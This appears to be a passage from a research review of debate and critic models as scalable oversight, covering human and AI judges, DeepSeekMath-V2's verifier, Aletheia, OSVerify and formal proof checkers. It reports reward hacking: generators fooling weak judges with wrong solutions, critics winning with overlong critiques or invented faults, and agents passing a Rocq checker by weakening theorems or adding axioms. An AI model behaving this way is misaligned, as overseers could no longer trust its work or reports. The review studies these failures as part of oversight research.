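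The effect depended on how sure the judges were beforehand. In each cell below, the first figure is for debate and the second for consultancy.

| Confidence before | Final accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 76.7%, 56.4% | 11.8%, 40.7% | 61.5%, 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 66.7%, 56.3% | 20.2%, 35.6% | 50.0%, 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 70.7%, 63.4% | 13.1%, 26.7% | 33.3%, 41.9% |

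Debate did better than consultancy mainly because judges kept more right answers. The differences in how many wrong answers judges corrected are too small to be reliable, and the most confident judges corrected more with consultancy than with debate.

The last two columns are harm and fix rates, so we can use the accounting rule to work out each group's accuracy before the debate, which was about 57% for low confidence, 56% for moderate and 70% for strong. Debate added about 20 points for the least confident judges, 11 for the middle group and only 1 for the most confident. The most confident judges had a lower fix rate, and they also had fewer errors to fix because they were right more often before the debate.

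Judges' confidence also matched the outcomes more closely after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

The comparison with consultancy depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. The published figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, judges would do as well with a consultant that was right 70% of the time as they did with debate, and better with a more reliable one. These results support debate over an untrustworthy consultant, but a good chatbot that gives its honest answer might do better than either.

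### A test on less familiar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

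Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The gain after debate is statistically significant, but some of it may reflect an unusually low start, since about half of the judges should have been right before the debate by chance. The percentages fit groups of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, which is too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the nine-point gap between the final scores.

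Results from other groups in the same study make the gain more believable. Among people who read a debate before discussing it with other judges, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, although this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussion did not improve accuracy further. When the researchers combined judges' independent verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

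Verdicts given with high confidence after the debate were also more likely to be right. Across the people who judged alone and those who went on to a discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to an expert.

### Models as judges

AI judges gained much less from the same debates. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not told them to hold any particular belief.

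| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models were far more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate, though the paper's title could suggest the opposite. They probably knew many of the facts from training. If a judge was already 92% accurate, a debate that fixed half of its errors would still lower its accuracy if it also made 5% of its right answers wrong.

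Carro and colleagues also instructed models to believe either the truth or a falsehood about each subject, which brought their initial accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the instructed belief was true, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. These results are hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

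Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges with assigned personas and got more favourable results. After debates on COVID-19 claims, judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for judges without personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

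Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps a weaker model judge solutions. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The generator wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. After a second round of arguments, the judge labeled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, the generator defended its solution without a critic. The generator always defended its own answer, so the researchers did not force it to argue for something false.

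The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts, without and with the critic.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
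| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mostly because the baseline improved.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its opinion instead of checking it. All five pairs had a model that was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough to produce a gain.

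Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Judges made this error 7 to 10 points less often, and they did not reject correct solutions more often. The critic gave the judge something concrete to test, such as an input that would make the program fail. On the programming problems, adding a second independent adviser did not close the gap with debate, so the critic contributed more than extra computation.

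Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A developer collecting verdicts could therefore leave out the replies, at least when the debaters are untrained.

In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got similar verdicts by asking the critic alone. A judge adds more protection if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. The explanation also rests on only five pairs. In both failures, the critic lacked an advantage and the judge checked less, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the failure.

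### Letting the debaters change their minds

In an assigned debate, one side must keep defending a wrong answer even if the other has refuted it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the two models concede. Each model reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the premise or step on which they differ), and keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

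The researchers tested this on 620 hard multiple-choice questions that one of the two models had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. The table shows average results across three question sets and two weak judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% |
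| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Choosing randomly between the two answers would give 50%, so the debates gave the judge two answers to consider but didn't help the judge choose the right one. Always following the stronger model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. A developer could identify the stronger model by testing both on other questions.

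The second pair did beat its stronger member, by 2.7 points. With the first pair, answers were less accurate when the models talked to each other than when the judge saw their separate arguments. GPT-4o changed its answer easily and often abandoned a correct one.

Disagreement resolution also leaves little for a judge to do. The two models agreed on 98% of the questions by the end, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two weak judges, adopted the agreed answer almost every time. The method is therefore closer to peer debate than to judged debate, and its accuracy depends mostly on which model changes its answer. The researchers assume both models are trying to find the truth. If the models agreed on a false answer, a weak judge would probably accept it.

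### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Debate looks good compared with an adviser that researchers force to be wrong half the time, but much less good compared with the stronger model's own answer. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the 49.2% result is 30 points better than the judge alone, no better than a coin toss, and 15 points worse than the stronger model.

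The judge's existing knowledge matters too. People who knew little about mirror life, and models that couldn't read the story, had more to learn from the debaters than models that already knew most of the answers. Those models also had more correct answers to lose. But knowing little doesn't guarantee that a judge will benefit. Gemma got worse after reading debates, and Carro and colleagues suggest that small models can't evaluate a strong debater's arguments.

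Weak judges benefited in one 2026 study but not in another, probably because the tasks differed. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the ARC puzzles, yet a critic helped it a great deal. A judge can test a proposed rule against the puzzle's example grids, but a weak judge can't test a claim about graduate-level chemistry this way, so it has to decide which debater sounds right.

The rules of the debate also determine how much a judge can infer from an objection. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution, so its disagreement was itself evidence of a mistake. When debaters are assigned sides, one of them objects to every right answer too, and the judge can learn only from the content of the arguments. Most critique loops are closer to the first arrangement, which relies on the critic reporting its actual assessment.

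### Debaters trained to win

None of these debates between models used debaters trained to beat each other in front of the judge being tested. Such training could make debaters better at exposing errors or better at fooling the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested at Google DeepMind whether critiques help a judge assess solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the generator, which wrote the solutions, and the critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. For example, if six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution.

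Without a critic, the generator learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers.

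The stability matters more than the two points because, when nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, the debate runs used a learning rate only a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower training may explain part of the delay before the judge became unreliable.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. The limit is a cruder version of the highlight weight in CriticGPT's search, since both restrict how much a critic can say to reduce the number of objections that mislead the judge.

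## Reports from working systems: proofs, code and documents

A report on a working system can show that a combination of models, tools and checks solves hard problems, but usually not how much the critic contributed, because the developers changed several things at once.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system, in which one agent writes a solution and a second reviews it without seeing the first one's reasoning. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved 63 of 100 theorems, and software checked every step of the finished proofs. The same model in an ordinary coding tool proved 34 and made no further progress after about 30 hours.

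The 29 extra proofs are genuine, but it is unclear how many came from criticism. The system also had a library of lemmas from earlier proofs and kept working productively for up to 150 hours. The researchers acknowledge that the two set-ups may have used different amounts of computation and that they did not isolate the effect of every component. They also did not fully measure how often the reviewer raised false alarms or accepted faulty work.

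### Rewarding a critic for real faults

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and also criticises them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how they trained the critic, which they call a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the faults and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
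- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale. The critic's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

This reward depended only on the score, so the critic could get the full reward while inventing faults. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because step 4 omits a case. A critic that also gave 0.5 but reported a nonexistent error in step 2 would get the full reward. A generator that followed that critique would then rewrite a sound step and leave the gap in step 4.

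To fix this, the researchers added meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a sample of the critic's analyses, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, the critic would now get little or no reward, because the error it reported was imaginary, even though its score was right.

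After this training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The critic had apparently become better at explaining what was wrong with a proof without becoming better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Even the improvement in its explanations is uncertain, because the meta-verifier graded them and the critic had been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier. It may partly have learned to produce whatever the meta-verifier grades highly. Grades from mathematicians for analyses written before and after the training would have been better evidence.

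Meta-verification also can't catch faults the critic missed, because it checks only the faults the critic reports. To catch more of them, Shao and colleagues ran the critic several times on each new training proof and had the meta-verifier vote on every analysis that reported a fault. If the votes upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they upheld no reported fault, it received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

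### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The critic then served as the judge for training the generator. At first, when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. The researchers therefore gave it a reward with two parts:

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis)

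A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect scores 0. If it rates the same proof 0 and correctly explains why the proof fails, it scores 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. This scoring therefore rewards accurately reporting a failed proof, but rewards solving the problem much more.

### Many proofs and many checks

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses from its checks, favoring those that report faults. The generator writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks.

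Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks works only if false alarms are rare. If the critic wrongly objected to a correct proof in 5% of independent checks, the proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. With false alarms in 1% of checks, it would pass 53% of the time. The rule can also catch flaws that the critic usually misses, though not flaws that it always misses. If the critic detects a flaw in only 5% of checks, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 will catch it.

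Mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

DeepSeek's system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. DeepSeek arranged the grading itself. The results show that a system with a trained critic can write very good proofs, but they include no run in which the generator used the same amount of computation without criticism.

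Math contests such as the IMO may no longer be hard enough to show whether a critic helps the strongest models. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO both with and without the reviewing system. Kimi K3, a large open model, solved four without it and six with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four either way.

DeepSeek used its own critic rather than mathematicians to grade two other results. In one, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems that DeepSeek had collected. In the other, its proofs of problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist scored higher as the researchers allowed more rounds of self-critique, up to eight attempts in all. The second result is the paper's most direct evidence that revision helps. However, DeepSeek had trained the generator to satisfy this kind of critic, so the revisions may have become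 more convincing to the critic without all becoming more correct.

The automatic grader in *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs in theoretical computer science, half of which were correct. But it could compare each attempt with a reference proof, which a critic can't do for an unsolved problem. The 90% may also be too high, because the paper in one place describes the 100 proofs as held out and in another describes them as the material for tuning the grader's prompt.

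### Flawed proofs that pass

Google's Aletheia works on research mathematics, where there is often no reference proof. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, it has a generator, a verifier (the critic) and a reviser, all running on the model Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention and helped mathematicians write another. They also ran it on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four autonomously.

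A smaller test shows Aletheia's errors more clearly. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released FirstProof, a set of ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on the questions and asked mathematicians, some with ties to Google, to assess the results. A majority of the assessors judged six questions solved, based on the better of the two proofs for each, though two of the seven assessors for Question 8 disagreed. An internal OpenAI model solved about five, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

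Neither version gave an answer to the other four questions. They either reported that they had found no solution or ran out of time. This restraint is useful, because an expert can spend days on a proof that turns out to be wrong. But each version submitted six proofs, and three of the twelve were unsatisfactory:

- On Question 5, one version interpreted a technical term in an outdated sense and answered a different question.
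- On Question 7, one proof used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a space's shape, without establishing the conditions that the rule requires.
- On Question 8, the assessors judged one proof inadequate.

In all three cases, the other version's proof was acceptable. The two versions solved four and five questions on their own, so the headline result of six depends on someone choosing the better proof. Feng and colleagues say they used their own expertise to choose.

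All three bad proofs had also passed a final review, in which the team instructed Gemini 3 Deep Think to act as a journal referee and classify each proof as correct, fixable or wrong. The model rejected a proof of Question 3. It classified the faulty proof of Question 7 as fixable and rewrote it, but the new version was still critically flawed. It approved the other two bad proofs without changes.

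Question 7 also needed far more computation than earlier problems, partly because the proofs needed more exchanges with the critic before they passed. Repeated submission can let errors through. If a critic misses 5% of flawed proofs, a generator that submits 20 independent flawed proofs has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Passing on the twentieth attempt is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct than passing on the first.

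Another open system, *QED* (2026), solved five of the 18 research projects its developers tried. The developers found that models often skip the hardest part of a proof and concentrate on the easy steps. A critic could mistake such a proof for a thorough one. QED therefore makes the generator label the key original steps, and its critic enforces this.

### Valid proofs that fail

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested a stricter critic on 21 proofs of the FirstProof questions, including most of Aletheia's.

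The critic splits a proof into steps and tries to write each one out in more detail. For every step, it must list which facts come from the proof itself, which come from other publications and which are trivial. It approves the step only if it can support every outside fact with a proof or a precise source. To call a step flawed, it must point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and then recheck that objection. If it makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, it rejects the proof.

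Sun compared this method with simpler prompts. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, out of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex agent judges the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex agent checks each sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-level critic | 8 | 10 |

Only the strict critic rejected Aletheia's flawed proof of Question 7. But it also failed to validate Aletheia's good proof of the same question and both of Aletheia's proofs of Question 10. It classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the sentence-by-sentence check.

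The critic's objection to the Question 10 proofs was reasonable. The proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the question describes as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which would make the division undefined. Specialists assume that the diagonal entries are positive, because they nearly always are for matrices of this kind. The proofs are valid under that assumption, but the critic did not make it.

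The critic rejected the valid proof of Question 7 for a similar reason. The proof takes for granted, as researchers in this field do, that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The critic validated the proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

The harm from such an objection depends on how the system uses it. In a critique loop, the generator could add a sentence stating the assumption, which would improve the proof. If the critic serves as a filter, the system discards a correct result.

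The sample is too small to show that the strict critic misses nothing. A critic that missed a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects the model had seen discussions of the questions online.

### Searching for errors and confirming them

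A developer can also decide in advance what share of valid proofs a critic may reject. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) set such a limit in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, then try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible within it.

OSVerify divides the critic's work between two agents. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, and so on with smaller and smaller pieces. It reports anything suspicious, so it produces many false alarms. The validator examines one reported error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The validator's check is much like DeepSeek's meta-verification, but it runs whenever OSVerify assesses a proof.

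The validator judges each error several times, and the share of "serious" verdicts becomes that error's score. The proof's score is the highest of its errors' scores. Suppose the proposer reports three errors and the validator judges them serious 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. The proof then scores 0.9, and OSVerify rejects it if the threshold is 0.9 or lower.

The researchers compared this with voting, in which the same model judges the whole proof many times. They chose fairly weak models so that the problems would be hard for the critic. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones.

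| Model and test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, competition problems (Putnam100) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, research questions (FirstProof-Eval) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, competition problems (Putnam100) | 58.1% | 82.9% | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini, research questions (FirstProof-Eval) | 42.6% | 60.0% | not reported |

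More votes would probably not have closed the gap, because the benefit of extra votes levelled off with gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that dividing the work matters more than the amount of computation, and it makes the comparison more informative about the critic than most system reports. The gain was smaller on a third set of problems, H2V, where GPT-5 mini rejected 82.9% of invalid proofs by voting and 85.7% with OSVerify.

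The practical benefit is less work for experts. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, the number that an expert must read to find one valid proof is

1 + (1 − p)(share of invalid proofs accepted) / (p × share of valid proofs accepted)

Suppose that one proof in 100 is valid and the filter accepts 95% of valid proofs. Given the gpt-oss-120b results on research questions, an expert would read about 68 proofs for each valid one after voting, 45 after OSVerify and 40 after OSVerify with the trained validator. That is much less reading, but nearly all of the proofs that reach the expert are still wrong.

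Under a stricter limit that allowed no valid proofs to be rejected, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version rejected none of the invalid competition proofs. Training the validator raised the share rejected to 85.8%. These figures depend on choosing the right threshold, which anyone using the system on new problems would have to estimate from proofs that experts had already checked.

### Checking finished papers

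Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 preprints from OpenAI and report that it found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had missed. They say that the original authors confirmed errors it found in research papers. Their confirmation is better evidence than a grade from another model, because authors have little reason to accept false criticism of their own work.

Confirmed errors show that a critic can find real problems, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms or how many errors it misses. A critic that reported 50 faults in a paper and was right about only one would still have found a real error. A mistake also may not invalidate a paper's main result, which is why OSVerify distinguishes minor errors from serious ones.

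In another trial, OSVerify was the critic in a system that solves mathematics problems. The researchers report that it helped settle three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of proposed links between number theory and other fields, and that experts confirmed the proofs. As with other system reports, we can't tell from this success whether the solver would have found the proofs with a simpler critic.

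### Machine-checked proofs and code

Software can check every step of a proof that has been translated into a formal language such as Lean, so the proof's validity no longer depends on a model's judgement. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined formal checking with model critique in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Their first agent, Rethlas, runs an ordinary critique loop whose critic also looks for misused citations. When the critic accepts a proof, a second agent, Archon, translates it into Lean.

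The system's proof settled a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. To translate the proof into Lean, Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in it and in the papers it cited. The critic had therefore accepted an argument that was incomplete by Lean's standards, though repairable. The translation gave greater assurance that the gaps could be filled.

A formal proof checker still needs a second check on what the agent has proved. *RAIN* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs about software for Rocq, another proof checker. An agent can pass the checker by changing the theorem to an easier one, skipping a proof or adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. The system therefore compares the theorem before and after the agent's work, rejects these shortcuts and ignores the agent's claim of success.

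Most code comes with tests instead of proofs. Zhang and colleagues let the generator and reviewer write and run their own tests for the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The website Codeforces then graded the programs on tests the agents had not seen.

| Model | Ordinary coding tool, out of 600 | With reviewing system, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 | 600 |
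| Kimi K3 | 400 | 600 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 | 428 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 | 411 |

All four models improved. A library of background knowledge can't explain the gains, because the system had none for this contest, but extra computation could. The gains ranged from 38 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most it could gain, to 200 for Kimi K3.

Contest problems have precise specifications and a complete set of hidden tests. Everyday code review usually has neither, so a company that deploys a critic may count how many of the critic's comments programmers act on. This count doesn't give the false-alarm rate. Suppose a critic makes 100 comments and programmers act on 60. Some of those 60 may have led to harmless changes that fixed nothing, and some of the 40 that programmers ignored may describe real bugs. The count also leaves out every bug the critic missed. To measure those, the company has to insert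 known bugs, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, or trace later failures back to code the critic had approved.
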